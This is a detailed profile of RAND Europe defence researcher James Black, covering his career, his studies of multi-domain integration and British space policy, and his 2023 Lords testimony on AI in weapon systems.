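# James Black of RAND Europe and his defence and security research

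## Education, career and role at RAND Europe

James Black is a British defence researcher and a deputy director for defence and security at RAND Europe, the European arm of the American non-profit research institute RAND. He is also RAND's European lead for space. He studies military strategy, alliances, equipment purchasing, warfare in space and, more recently, the military uses of artificial intelligence. Governments and international bodies, often including the UK's Ministry of Defence (MOD), pay for much of this work, and Black usually does it as part of a team.

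### RAND Europe and its commissioned studies

RAND Europe began as the European-American Center for Policy Analysis, in rooms at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. According to RAND Europe's short history for its thirtieth anniversary, it took its present name five years later and then bought a transport economics consultancy in The Hague that had a small branch office in Cambridge. That office grew enough for RAND Europe to consolidate its operations there in 2006, and two years later it opened a Brussels office for EU clients. Today RAND Europe consists of three non-profit entities, one each in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands, and its researchers work on health care and education as well as defence.

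*Centre for Defence Economics and Acquisition*, a RAND Europe publication, describes the organisation fairly accurately as "part academic institution and part consultancy". Staff publish research reports that anyone can read, but often a client has paid for the report and chosen its question. RAND as a whole also raises philanthropic money for questions that may be too big or too new for its clients to take on.

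Some of RAND Europe's studies start with a client's problem. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending, had reported for years on delays and cost overruns in the MOD's equipment programmes. It then hired RAND Europe to find the underlying causes, according to RAND Europe's *Assessing the challenges in UK defence equipment acquisition*. Other studies start with an apparently competitive bid. In its *RCloud Tasking Form*, a bid for a government research task, RAND Europe quoted a firm price of £194,813 before VAT for eight months' work, from October 2021 to June 2022. The task has no evident link to Black, but it suggests that such a study occupies a few people for part of a year. RAND Europe also leads the Global Strategic Partnership, a consortium of research, academic and industry organisations that provides the MOD with continuing analytical support.

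Once the work is under way, the team may gather evidence through interviews, data analysis, scenario planning or a wargame, a structured exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict. The choice depends on the question. Under RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022), staff apply the same criteria at the start of a project, during it and when reviewers assess the finished product. Teams have to report their sources of support, assumptions, methods and limitations as far as is feasible. According to RAND's *Research Integrity*, the institute also screens projects for conflicts of interest and discloses who funded its published research.

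These are RAND's accounts of its own procedures. They describe what a reviewer is supposed to check, but not how rigorously any particular reviewer checked it. Review can also do little about the choice of question, which the client made before the team began.

*Defence and security after Brexit*, a 2017 study of what leaving the EU might mean for British defence, has five authors: Black, Alex Hall, Kate Cox, Marta Kepe and Erik Silfversten. It includes a notice that RAND's publications "do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its research clients and sponsors". This distinguishes the authors' views from those of whoever paid for the study, but it is harder to tell Black's own views from those of his co-authors.

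### Education and first jobs

Black took a BA with honours in history at Cambridge, where he was a scholar, a title that Cambridge colleges generally give for strong examination results. He then took a double master's degree in international security at Sciences Po in Paris and the London School of Economics (LSE). CSaP's *James Black*, a profile at the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, gives the fullest account of his studies and states that he graduated from the double degree summa cum laude. UG Security Platform's *James Black*, a speaker biography from a Georgian university, gives the subject as "International Security and International Relations". The two schools may have used different names for their halves of the programme.

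Before RAND, he worked in the UK Parliament and at the Defence and Security Programme of Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation. His biographies give no dates or job titles for either role, so it is unclear which came first, or whether he worked in Parliament for a member, a party or the parliamentary staff. Some shorter biographies mention only Parliament.

### From analyst to deputy director

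His biographies also omit the year he joined RAND Europe. The available evidence is a series of job titles on dated documents, each of which shows only that he held the post by that date.

| Post | Held by |
|---|---|
| Analyst | March 2017 |
| Senior analyst | January 2018 |
| Research leader | No date; presumably between January 2018 and April 2023 |
| Assistant director | April 2023 |
| Deputy director | July 2025 |

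Black was an analyst in March 2017, according to the author note to Hall and Black (2017), *How Will Defence and Security Be Affected by Brexit?*, a commentary he wrote with the director of his research group. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2017) lists him with the same title on 28 March, when he and Hall appeared before the Commons Defence Committee. By January 2018 he was a senior analyst, according to the note to Black and Grand-Clement (2018), *Is Macron Set to 'Take Back Control' of UK-France Border After Brexit?*.

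There is little record of the next five years. The Georgian biography, which is undated, lists him as a research leader, the grade of someone who runs studies. He was assistant director by April 2023. UK Parliament's *James Black*, a list of his appearances as a witness, gives him that title in its entry for 19 April 2023. The dates in this list can be some weeks later than the hearings, so he may have held the post slightly earlier.

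Black's last promotion is easier to date. On 19 May 2025 he gave evidence in the House of Lords as assistant director, according to the UK Engagement with Space Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). On 15 July he introduced himself to MPs as deputy director, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). These transcripts suggest he was promoted in the eight weeks between them. However, Defence iQ's *James Black*, a biography for a conference that opened on 20 May 2025, gives his title as deputy director in the heading and assistant director in the first sentence. Either the organisers changed the heading later or he was already moving between the two posts that month.

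In July 2026, RAND Europe's *Research Staff* listed him as "Deputy Director, Defence and Security; European Lead, Space". Many older pages are out of date. Prospect magazine's author page, *James Black*, still lists him as an analyst, HuffPost's *James Black* lists him as a senior analyst, and *James Black* on Encompass, a site about European affairs, lists him as an assistant director. UK Parliament's *RAND Europe* combines the titles that all of the organisation's witnesses have used. The "Deputy Director (Defence)" in that list is Ben Wilkinson rather than Black, and Wilkinson used the title when he appeared before the Lords International Relations and Defence Committee.

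### What the posts involve

Black is one of the deputy directors of his research group at RAND Europe. He told a Lords committee in November 2025 that he was "a deputy director" (International Relations and Defence Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025), and CSaP's *Erik Silfversten* gives the same rank to Silfversten, his co-author on the Brexit report. Delphi Economic Forum's *Ruth Harris* describes the group as more than 40 researchers under Harris, a former Royal Air Force officer who became its director in 2019. She has since been promoted to executive director for National Security and Data Science, her title in RAND's *Maneuver in the Marketplace*. The group has changed its name more than once, which explains some of the variety in Black's titles. It was Defence, Security and Infrastructure when he was a senior analyst and is now Defence, Security and Justice, though his own title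 keeps the shorter "Defence and Security".

As assistant director he had general management duties and led the Defence Strategy, Policy and Capability portfolio. In defence, a "capability" is the means of achieving a military effect, including people and training as well as equipment. ICDS's *James Black*, a conference biography from an Estonian defence think tank, describes the portfolio as research and wargaming for European defence ministries, armed forces, and EU and NATO institutions. He was responsible for all its studies, including the many that other people carried out. It is hard to tell whether he kept the portfolio when he was promoted. The later biography from SmallSat Europe, a satellite industry event, lists him as deputy director and does not mention the portfolio, but it was written for a space audience and omits most of his other work too.

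Black leads the RAND Europe Space Hub, the European side of the RAND Space Enterprise Initiative, which connects space research across RAND's offices worldwide. Much of the hub's work is civilian. RAND Europe lists recent projects that include evaluations of the UK's National Space Innovation Programme and of British investment in the European Space Agency. Black specialises in military space operations, deterrence, governance, and the space policies of governments, the EU and NATO. His colleagues cover space law, industry, sustainability and the management of traffic in orbit. Black may therefore not have worked on a particular RAND Europe space study, even though he leads the hub.

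Black has a looser link to the Centre for Defence Economics and Acquisition, which he advised while he was assistant director. The centre studies how governments buy military equipment, including the state of the defence market, whether industry has the workers and skills it needs, and the likely costs and risks of programmes. Lucia Retter, a research leader, co-directs it, according to CSaP's *Lucia Retter*.

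Black still does some research alongside his management work. The 2025 conference biography lists him as the lead designer of strategic exercises at the Royal College of Defence Studies, where senior officers and officials train. He was already working on these exercises as a senior analyst, so they are one of the longest-running parts of his career.

Outside RAND, Black was a non-resident NATO 2030 Fellow, a title that shares its name with the reform agenda allied leaders agreed in 2021. His fellowship had ended by 7 September 2023, when the Estonian biography described him as having "recently served" as a fellow. The Defence iQ biography still described the fellowship in the present tense in May 2025, most likely because somebody reused an old text.

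### Attributing views to Black

Several of these biographies share whole phrases. Defence iQ and Encompass, for instance, describe the space initiative in the same words, and the accounts of his portfolio barely differ. Black or RAND most likely supplied a text that the organisers trimmed, so the five pages that agree about his degrees may all repeat a single statement by Black. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but these biographies are meant to introduce a speaker. They list clients and the newspapers that have quoted him, and leave out any studies that a ministry ignored or forecasts that turned out wrong. Parliament's witness lists are better evidence for dates, though the witnesses presumably supplied their own titles there too.

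Secrecy is a bigger limitation. Black has led or conducted classified studies for governments, according to the UG Security Platform and SmallSat Europe biographies. His published reports are therefore only part of his work, and an outsider cannot tell how representative they are. Counting his publications to see what he cares about most would partly measure what his clients were willing to release.

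Joint authorship also makes it hard to identify Black's own views. *Command and Control in the Future* is a series for the MOD on how commanders direct their forces. Black is the first of five authors on the opening paper (Black, Lucas and colleagues) and the last of seven on the third (Ellis, Lucas and colleagues). Last place might mean that he supervised the paper or that he contributed least, and the order of names alone is not enough to tell which. The conclusions of both papers belong to the team, so it is a stretch to say that Black believes them unless he has repeated them elsewhere when speaking for himself.

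Black's own views are easiest to identify in testimony, interviews and commentary that he signed alone. Even in testimony, he often draws on RAND's research. He told MPs in July 2025 that "I also try to channel my well-informed colleagues". Two months earlier, before giving the Lords his judgement of British space policy, he declared that RAND had done research to inform the government's civil and defence space strategies. The judgements he offers in hearings are his own, but when he says that "we did a report" for the ministry and describes its contents, he is speaking for the team.

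A reference to "Black" at RAND could also mean Marigold Black, a researcher at RAND Australia.

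## Research on future warfare, multi-domain operations and space

Much of Black's published research outside AI is meant to help governments decide what their armed forces should prepare for. It covers how wars may change by the 2030s and 2040s, how separate services can fight together, and what a country of Britain's size should do in space.

### Planning for distant wars

A warship can take more than a decade to develop and then serve for another thirty years, so a ministry that orders one has to guess what war will look like decades later. The European Defence Agency, which helps EU states coordinate their military plans, has the same problem when it updates its Capability Development Plan. RAND Europe did the study behind the long-term part of the 2018 update, and Kepe, Black and colleagues presented the results in *Exploring Europe's capability requirements for 2035 and beyond*.

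They looked at society as well as weapons. They expected ageing and other demographic changes, inequality, urbanisation and the decline of traditional civic structures to put societies under pressure. They also expected disruptive technologies to reach many more people and groups. These predictions are too broad to judge right or wrong in 2035, and the authors warned that uncertainty about the future affects any study of this kind.

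CSaP's profile of Black describes his subject as decisions under "deep uncertainty", where nobody can estimate the probability or impact of events with confidence. RAND has methods for making such decisions, and Black and colleagues reviewed several in their first paper on command and control. In robust decision making, analysts test a plan against many possible futures, whereas conventional planners look for the best plan for the most likely one. The analysts find the conditions in which the plan fails and change it so that it does tolerably well in more of them. In assumption-based planning, planners start by identifying what a plan takes for granted. An army that relies on satellite navigation, for instance, would record the assumption that it will be available, decide which signs would show that the assumption was failing, and prepare an alternative. Both methods still depend on somebody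 thinking of the right futures to test.

### Multi-domain integration

Multi-domain integration is the attempt to make operations across several military domains routine. British doctrine divides military activity into five domains: land, sea, air, space, and a combined cyber and electromagnetic domain. For example, a satellite might detect an enemy missile launcher on a coastal road. A network passes the image to a headquarters, a commander decides to attack, and a navy ship fires because it is closer than any aircraft. The target is on land, but the operation also depends on space, the sea and the radio spectrum.

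Multi-domain integration goes further than the older idea of "joint" operations, which in British usage generally means that at least two services take part. The army and the Royal Marines can run a joint operation entirely on land, and a single service may work in several domains, as the Royal Air Force does when its ground troops defend its airfields. Under multi-domain integration, commanders at every level should be able to combine whatever capabilities suit the task and coordinate them with civilian departments and allies.

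Much of this thinking is American. In the later Cold War, the Warsaw Pact outnumbered NATO three to one in Central Europe. In response, the US Army and Air Force developed AirLand Battle, a concept for using air and ground forces together to attack every layer of the Soviet formation at once, including the units waiting behind the front.

In 2020 the MOD's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC) was writing a British concept for multi-domain integration, and it asked a team led by RAND Europe whether Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had similar ideas. Over three weeks in May and June, the team reviewed open literature and earlier RAND research and interviewed five experts. DCDC used the results that summer and published its own concept in November. Black, Lynch and colleagues published the study's findings in 2022 as *Multi-Domain Integration in Defence*, with Black as first author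 and the contact for the study.

The team found no explicit equivalent of the British concept in any of the four countries, so it inferred what it could from their purchases, reforms and operations. China had the most relevant theory, "systems confrontation", in which an attacker targets the links and nodes that hold a modern force together instead of destroying its ships and aircraft one by one. Russian thinkers had a related idea of "disorganisation", disrupting an opponent's command so that it cannot coordinate. Iran expected the United States to attack its headquarters and wanted local commanders to be able to fight on without instructions. The evidence on North Korea was thinner. The team repeated reports that the country spent 10–20 per cent of its military budget on cyber warfare, a figure that outsiders can hardly check.

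The main lesson for Britain was that its opponents planned to attack the very connections it wanted to build. Black and Lynch (2020) had already argued in *Cyber Threats to NATO from a Multi-Domain Perspective* that greater dependence on networks increases vulnerability to disruption. Black and colleagues therefore called integration "not a panacea" and advised the ministry to build in resilience from the start. They also advised against copying the American approach wholesale. US planners were thinking mainly about China and the Pacific, while Britain is a medium power whose forces are more likely to fight in Europe and the North Atlantic.

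The authors did not present their findings as definitive, which seems right for three weeks' work. All five interviewees came from RAND, and interviews elsewhere might have produced more disagreement. One of the two reviewers was Ruth Harris, then the director of Black's research group. The University of Exeter and a consultancy also supported the study. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Multi-Domain Integration research* page lists the study as an "independent report", although the ministry chose the research question and used the findings.

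The material on Russia is also dated. The authors noted that Russia had structural problems, but they cited its battalion commanders in Ukraine as examples of creative multi-domain fighting. That praise looks generous after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, when its air and ground forces often coordinated badly. Black was more sceptical in his own later opinion piece for the Kyiv Independent. Russia had shot down one of its own large S-70 drones after it flew uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory, and he argued that Russia had been slow to achieve its high ambitions for its drones.

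### Where the chain can break

The attack on the missile launcher could fail at any stage, starting with the satellite. Retter, Black and Ogden (2022), in *Realising the Ambitions of the UK's Defence Space Strategy*, noted that satellites are difficult to hide, as there is very little in orbit to hide them behind. An opponent that knows when a satellite will pass overhead can move the launcher under cover. It can also jam the satellite's signals or attack the ground station that receives them.

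The network is another weak point. If several services send their data through one node, its loss affects all of them, and tighter integration spreads the damage further. A force with separate, clumsier systems might lose only one. Redundancy costs money and can slow a force down, but a very efficient network may fail all at once, a trade-off that appears in much of Black's work on the subject.

Once an image arrives, the commander still has to make sense of it. *Command and Control in the Future* partly addresses this problem. DCDC, which also serves as Sweden's doctrine centre, commissioned the four-paper series to inform British and Swedish thinking. For the first paper, Black and colleagues reviewed the literature and tested their interim findings at a workshop in Stockholm in March 2023. They listed information overload, cognitive bias and decision paralysis among the likely problems.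 More sensors can make all of these worse. A commander who sees forty possible launchers on a screen may take longer to decide than one who has a single blurred photograph, and the real launcher may have left by then.

The team proposed running several kinds of command system in parallel. Nuclear forces need a strict hierarchy, because everyone has to be certain that subordinates will follow orders. The same hierarchy would work badly in a relief operation with charities and foreign governments, which are not under British command. Across the full series, the researchers concluded that buying a new command system off the shelf would not be enough, and that the ministry would also have to change its training, organisation and culture.

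This advice is difficult to test. Black and colleagues acknowledged that researchers and commanders lack robust measures of whether a decision has worked in a complex situation, and that nobody can say definitively whether the operating environment is becoming more complex or just complex in different ways. They also noted that the ministry might already need to be flexible to carry out the reforms that would make it flexible. They suggested that change might take an external shock, or a radical reform pushed through by the old hierarchy. The UK Ministry of Defence's later concept note, *Developing Command and Control*, covers much of the same ground as the RAND papers, but it is hard to tell from outside how much the ministry took from them.

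The last stage is the strike, and a ship with no missiles left cannot hit the launcher, however good the network is. The same paper says of British forces generally that even the most efficient command system cannot succeed without enough forces and equipment to keep fighting.

A successful operation can also have effects the commander did not want. Black and colleagues gave the example of a cyber attack on an opponent's nuclear controls. The attack works only if the opponent does not know about it, but nuclear deterrence depends on both sides having a fairly accurate idea of each other's strength. An opponent that wrongly believes its weapons still work may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

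Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about the limits of integration. *Pathways Towards Multi-Domain Integration for UK Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, warns that integration can be counterproductive if nobody has properly defined its scope and the operations it is for. This criticises the concept as militaries pursue it rather than Black's study, which also called for the ministry to specify the problem in much more detail.

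### Satellites and medium powers

Armed forces use satellites to communicate, navigate, gather intelligence and guide weapons, and civilians depend on them too. In a House of Lords debate in July 2026, a member of the committee that had studied Britain's engagement with space said that about 18 per cent of GDP relied on satellites, and that a week without satellite navigation and timing would cost the economy £7 billion (Westminster Brief, *The Space Economy (UK Engagement with Space Committee Report)*). An attack on a navigation satellite could therefore do great harm to people with no part in the war.

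The study by Retter and colleagues concerned what Britain should do about this dependence. Black was the second of its three authors. DCDC commissioned the study for the MOD's Space Directorate, and the team worked on it from January to May 2021, while the ministry was drafting its space strategy. The researchers reviewed publications and government information, interviewed officials and academics, and held workshops with RAND's space researchers.

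Britain was starting with limited space capabilities. It had the Skynet communications satellites, a space operations centre, and a radar at RAF Fylingdales that is part of the American space surveillance network. The government had promised £1.4 billion over ten years for a new Space Command, surveillance satellites and other projects, but its national space budget was notably smaller than those of France, Germany and Japan.

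The ministry could own a capability, collaborate on it with allies or industry, or buy access to a commercial service. For example, if Britain owns an imaging satellite, it decides where to point the camera, but it has to pay for the whole system and replace it when it fails. A shared satellite costs less, though the partners may want to photograph different places on the same day. Buying pictures from a company is usually the quickest option, but the company has other customers and might withdraw its service in a crisis.

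Retter and colleagues recommended owning capabilities where necessary, collaborating where possible and buying access where prudent. They argued that a nationally owned system was not always the best choice, even when Britain could afford one. They also expected the MOD to be too small a customer to shape the market for many space products. The advice is sensible, but it is hard to decide what counts as "necessary", and officials who want their own satellite can usually find a reason to call it that. The team supplied a decision tool for comparing costs and risks, which makes the reasoning easier to inspect but does not determine how much independence is worth.

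Britain is a medium power but can still offer its allies something. Fylingdales is valuable to the United States partly because of its location, and Britain also has specialised companies and some influence over international rules for space. The authors were less well placed to judge the commercial side. Much of their advice concerned what industry could provide, but they said they would need to consult industry further.

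Progress since then has been slow. Antrobus (2026), in *Reflections on UK Spacepower*, described a familiar pattern of "ambition outpacing action". He cited a Royal Society estimate that Britain spends less than 0.05 per cent of GDP on space, which puts it 16th in the world. *How can the UK be a winner in the new global space race?*, UK Parliament's summary of the Lords committee's report, similarly concludes that the ambitions of the 2021 National Space Strategy have not become reality. This suggests that the RAND study had a limited effect on policy, but it does not count against the study itself, since a ministry can ignore good advice or lack the money to follow it.

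### Dual-use systems and deterrence

Many space systems are dual-use, meaning they can serve both civilian and military purposes. ClearSpace, a company that hopes to remove debris from orbit, brought the Lords committee a robotic arm designed to catch satellites. Such an arm could presumably catch someone else's working satellite as well as a dead one. The equipment may be the same in both cases, so other countries have to judge the operator's intentions.

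Kari Bingen of CSIS, an American think tank, said at its May 2026 event *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* that Chinese satellites had made increasingly sophisticated approaches to other objects in geosynchronous orbit, the high orbit that many communications satellites use. Such a manoeuvre could be an inspection, a repair or practice for an attack, and a government that misjudges which it is might start the conflict it was trying to avoid.

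Black's most recent space study, *Exploring Duality in Space* (Langeland, Agachi and colleagues, 2026), concerns this risk. He is third of the 15 authors listed on the report, which is the first product of a three-year RAND project. In spring 2025, the team reviewed literature on countries in the Americas, Europe, Eurasia and the Indo-Pacific. It then used the results in online workshops with regional experts. The team found that countries commonly have no explicit rule for separating civilian from military uses. Observers have to infer a country's position from its laws, policies and diplomacy, and some governments are deliberately ambiguous.

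So far, the project has described the problem. The team plans further workshops and a final report on possible international rules, with work continuing into 2027. An agreement to remove ambiguity will probably be hard to reach, because some of the countries needed for it find ambiguity useful.

It also complicates deterrence. A government can deter an attack on its satellites by threatening to punish the attacker, in space or elsewhere, or by making the attack pointless. The threat of punishment works only if the government can tell that an attack has happened and who was responsible, which is harder when the weapon looks like a repair vehicle. The second approach, deterrence by denial, requires spare satellites, help from allies or alternatives on the ground, so that losing one satellite makes little difference. Denial may suit a medium power such as Britain better, because it has few satellites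 and limited means of retaliating in orbit but can arrange to use satellites that belong to others.

Black's biography for SmallSat Europe also lists lessons from Ukraine among his interests, but other RAND researchers wrote the May 2025 report on the use of space in that war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What the US Can Learn From the Ukraine War's Space Front*, they recommended new partnerships with commercial companies and alternative tools that could withstand attack. This is close to the advice that Black and his colleagues gave Britain in 2022, though the later report drew on three years of wartime evidence.

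RAND Europe's *Future uses of space out to 2050* identified about 200 possible uses of space and sorted them into 15 groups, from agriculture and tourism to illicit activities. The team expected innovation and cheaper launches to encourage new markets, and regulation and social attitudes to hold them back. The UK Space Agency commissioned the study from RAND's futures centre and its Space Enterprise Initiative. Black leads the initiative's European side, but his exact part in the study is uncertain because the summary credits no individual researchers.

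### Wargames at the Royal College of Defence Studies

Black designs exercises for the Royal College of Defence Studies in which players make such decisions themselves. CSaP's profile mentions one for the Senior Course, but none of his biographies describes the scenarios, rules or results, so outsiders have little basis for judging how good the exercises are.

In a typical strategic wargame, teams represent governments or other organisations. Each team receives a situation and decides what to do. An umpire or a set of rules then determines the consequences, which become the starting point for the next round. A designer could, for example, let one team rely on satellite images for two rounds and then take them away. The players would find out whether they had a backup, who had the authority to use it, and whether their allies had been counting on the same one.

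Problems of this kind are easy to miss in a written plan. People tend to agree to "coordinate with allies" until an ally refuses, and in a game they have to deal with the refusal. A game also gives senior officers and officials some practice at making joint decisions with incomplete information, which is the main reason to use one on a training course.

A game is much weaker evidence about what would happen in a real war. If one group of players escalates a crisis, this shows that escalation is possible in that scenario, but it gives no reliable probability because another group might do the opposite. The designers decide which actions are available and how well they work, so the result may partly reflect their assumptions. British officers playing the Russian government may also make the decisions British officers would make. Black and colleagues warned about the same mistake in their multi-domain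 study, advising the ministry not to project Western ideas onto its opponents. Repeating a game with different players and rules helps, but a college course has limited time for it.

### Frequent collaborators

Thirteen of Black's publications on subjects other than AI, dating from 2017 to 2026, give some idea of whom he works with. They include his two early Brexit commentaries and Black, Ogden and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Emerging Technology for UK Space Regulation Policy*. Eight colleagues from the research and commentary in this group stand out:

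| Co-author | Shared publications | Subject |
|---|---:|---|
| Rebecca Lucas | 4 | Command and control |
| Conlan Ellis | 3 | Command and control |
| Theodora Ogden | 2 | Space strategy and regulation |
| Mélusine Lebret | 2 | Space regulation and dual-use systems |
| Alice Lynch | 2 | Multi-domain operations and cyber threats |
| Marta Kepe | 2 | Brexit and future European capabilities |
| Alex Hall | 2 | Brexit |
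| John Kennedy | 2 | Command and control, dual-use space systems |

The count exaggerates Lucas's and Ellis's lead, because all their publications with Black come from the four-paper series for DCDC. Ogden and Lebret have each worked with him on two separate space projects and belong to the Space Hub that he leads, so these look more like continuing partnerships. Including classified studies could change the order completely.

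## Evidence to Parliament and public commentary

On the morning of 20 April 2023, Black answered questions from the House of Lords Committee on AI in Weapon Systems, which the Lords had set up that January. Over ten months the committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns for international controls on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action.

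Black, then an assistant director, gave evidence to the AI in Weapon Systems Committee alongside three other witnesses (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Kenneth Payne was a professor of strategy at King's College London. Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer who had advised the prime minister on science and technology, worked for the technology company Fujitsu but spoke in a personal capacity. Courtney Bowman was responsible for privacy and civil liberties engineering at Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces. None of the witnesses called for a ban on weapons that use AI, so they mostly disagreed about the conditions under which armed forces should use them.

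### Speed and escalation

The chair, Lord Lisvane, first asked how AI would affect the speed of escalation. Dear compared war with financial markets, where automated trades take about four thousandths of a second and built-in delays, or "speed bumps", stop errors from spreading. A regulator can impose the delay on every trader, but nobody can impose one on every side in a war, so a country that slows down its own systems may lose to one that does not.

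Black replied that the risk depends not only on speed but also on the safeguards and on how well each side understands the other. AI might help analysts study how an adversary makes decisions and how it is likely to interpret a signal. But the adversary may be using AI too, so British officials would have to understand both the foreign leaders and the AI systems they use for advice. Black called these "quite complex, recursive questions". He added that much of the theory of deterrence dates from the Cold War, when there were two main sides and humans made the decisions.

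Payne was more worried. He described an American RAND wargame in which teams of humans and machines faced each other and the crisis escalated quickly. The players did not know how much the other side had delegated to automatic systems, so they felt they had to strike first. One tabletop exercise shows only that this can happen, but the cause was the kind of ignorance Black had described. That ignorance would be difficult to reduce because, as Black later told the committee, outsiders can hardly tell what rules a weapon is following, even after an adversary has deployed it.

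### How safe is safe enough?

Lord Clement-Jones, who had proposed the inquiry, asked whether AI weapons raised any new issues. Dear thought existing law was enough, if the armed forces applied it more rigorously. He proposed measuring how often people make mistakes in a task and then testing machines on the same task. He argued that if a machine attacked fewer wrong targets and missed fewer real ones, it would be unethical not to delegate authority to it. He added that a bereaved parent might one day sue the MOD for relying on a human.

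Black agreed that the legal structures and the ministry's procedures for approving new weapons were in place, but he did not think test results could settle the matter. People still disagree about whether a driverless car has to be as good as the average driver or much better. He called this a political and cultural choice and said some of the same reasoning applied to weapons.

A commander who sends a soldier into a dangerous situation accepts some risk that the soldier will behave badly, but nobody has to specify how much. Black argued that translating such decisions into code forces governments to be much more explicit. He also warned that a new system might change the culture and incentives of the organisation using it, which testing the machine alone would not reveal.

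The other two witnesses had deeper objections to Dear's test. Payne pointed out that no human does the job of a swarm of 10,000 drones, so for some weapons there is nothing to compare the machine with. Bowman argued that machines, in their current and foreseeable forms, cannot make the value judgements that the law requires. For example, an attack has to be proportionate, which means that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. A machine might estimate casualties very accurately, but a person would still have to judge whether the military advantage justified them.

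Dear's approach is fairly convincing for a narrow task such as recognising an incoming missile. It is much less convincing for an attack on a building full of civilians, where experienced officers may disagree about the right answer. Black's position is compatible with either view of delegation, partly because he never said how safe a weapon should be.

### Export controls and regulation

Asked about non-state actors, Black first discussed companies. He said that early computing and the jet engine came out of government-funded laboratories, whereas private firms now lead much of the work on AI and therefore shape the debate about governing it. He treated hostile groups as a separate problem, saying that the Islamic State group had already used commercial drones for reconnaissance and as crude bombs.

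Existing controls will probably do little to stop such groups from acquiring military AI. Governments designed those controls for missiles, engines and nuclear materials, which, unlike software, have to cross borders physically. Dear agreed that violent groups are hard to deter but thought people exaggerated the threat, because a cheap autonomous drone still has to fly and defenders can jam it or stop it with a net.

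Payne doubted that arms control would work at all. He said that governments cannot agree on what counts as AI, and that armed forces use it for tasks ranging from attacking targets to sorting pensions. Inspectors would be looking for computers and scientists rather than uranium enrichment plants, and any country that thought AI gave it a large advantage would have a strong reason to cheat. He said he was uncomfortable with this conclusion because he had wanted to argue the opposite.

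Black was less pessimistic. He described military AI as a sociotechnical system, meaning that the people and organisations around the technology matter as well as the technology, and he thought the social side was harder. He wanted an entirely new model of regulation that governments could update quickly and that would work in many bad futures, since nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. RAND's methods for planning under deep uncertainty follow the same reasoning. However, he did not say what the rules would contain or who would enforce them, and making rules flexible would not make them harder to break for a government that can hide its software.

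The hearing took place a few weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development. Payne called the idea wholly unrealistic, and Dear said the letter was "for the birds". Black gave no opinion on it, but he rejected the suggestion that government could bring AI development in house.

### From landmines to nuclear weapons

British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in the use of AI weapons, and the peers asked what this meant in practice. Black said the acceptable level of autonomy depends on the task, the setting and the consequences of a mistake.

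In reply to an earlier question about data, he compared a warship defending itself against a missile with an autonomous weapon in a crowded city. The warship operates in a relatively uncluttered environment, and there is little room for politically controversial bias in recognising a missile. The weapon in the city might have to look at people's faces and decide whether they are a threat, and data about people are much more likely to contain biases about race, gender or profession. Even perfectly unbiased data would not be enough if an adversary could tamper with them.

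Payne then suggested two clear cases. A ship's Phalanx gun has to fire at incoming missiles too quickly for a person to approve each decision. A nuclear launch may leave about 20 minutes for a decision, and the consequences are so large that a human should obviously make it. Black added the landmine, which explodes without a human decision at that moment. He argued that people broadly accept mines within existing legal limits because a mine cannot move and "decides" only whether something has stood on it. The difficult cases lie somewhere between the mine and the nuclear launch.

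The mine shows that simplicity alone does not make a weapon acceptable. It has almost no discretion, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and Britain and most other countries have banned anti-personnel mines. Black's other criterion, whether there is an alternative, seems more useful. Without an automatic defence, a hypersonic missile hits the ship, and the only other option may be not to send the ship at all. If a force can achieve a similar effect more safely, it has much less reason to accept the risk of an autonomous weapon.

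Black also did not think human control was always safer. Soldiers get tired, angry and traumatised, and a very small number commit war crimes. A fair comparison would have to include these failures.

Black finished by telling the committee that "the biggest risk is our lack of understanding of risk". Senior officers have earned promotion by flying aircraft, commanding ships or storming hills, and now they have to decide what to delegate to software. He wanted them to learn more about AI at every rank. Bowman wanted operators to understand a system's limitations and its level of confidence in a recommendation. Payne warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without enough thought. Training may reduce this bias, but an officer would still not have time to check thousands of decisions made by a swarm.

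### Countering weapons that Britain rejects

Baroness Hodgson asked whether designers could build in a way to disable these weapons if a group such as Islamic State got hold of them. Black thought this would be much harder for software than for hardware. Even a state that currently follows acceptable rules could change them if its regime changed or it felt more threatened.

He wanted Britain to maintain its own standards in its response. If it decided that swarms were unethical, for instance, he thought it should invest heavily in technology to defeat them. He also thought it should work with other countries to restrict hostile groups' access to companies and products, while accepting that some risk would remain.

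The policy may be harder to follow than it sounds. A defence against thousands of drones would probably have to choose its own targets, because no crew could approve every shot. By Black's reasoning about ships, this might well be acceptable, but Britain would still be building an autonomous weapon, and its rivals might not believe the system was purely defensive.

Britain would also have to buy the technology in time. Black joked that RAND's work on defence procurement was about making it "less bad". Officers change posts every two years, which encourages short-term decisions, and the ministry has struggled to buy ships and tanks within a decade, let alone software within six months. It also has little influence over foreign technology companies, because a British defence contract may be a tiny part of their revenue. Dear was harsher, saying he could not name a single major AI project that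 British forces had applied at scale and that had made a significant difference to how they fight.

### The comparison with space diplomacy

Near the end, the peers asked about an arms race. Payne had no doubt that one was under way. Black compared it with the competition in space, his other specialism. Britain was investing heavily in some military space capabilities but had renounced others, in particular missiles launched from the ground to destroy satellites. Black described this as a moratorium on development, though Britain's 2022 pledge covered only destructive tests.

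The Foreign Office had led an effort at the UN to agree on responsible behaviour in orbit, and Black thought Britain could play a similar part in talks on AI. Other governments may suspect that the United States or China is defending its own dominance when it proposes a rule. Britain faces less of this suspicion and can act as a broker for the many middle-sized countries that also vote at the UN. But it has to be credible, which in his view requires knowledgeable officials, good relations with industry and some real military capability.

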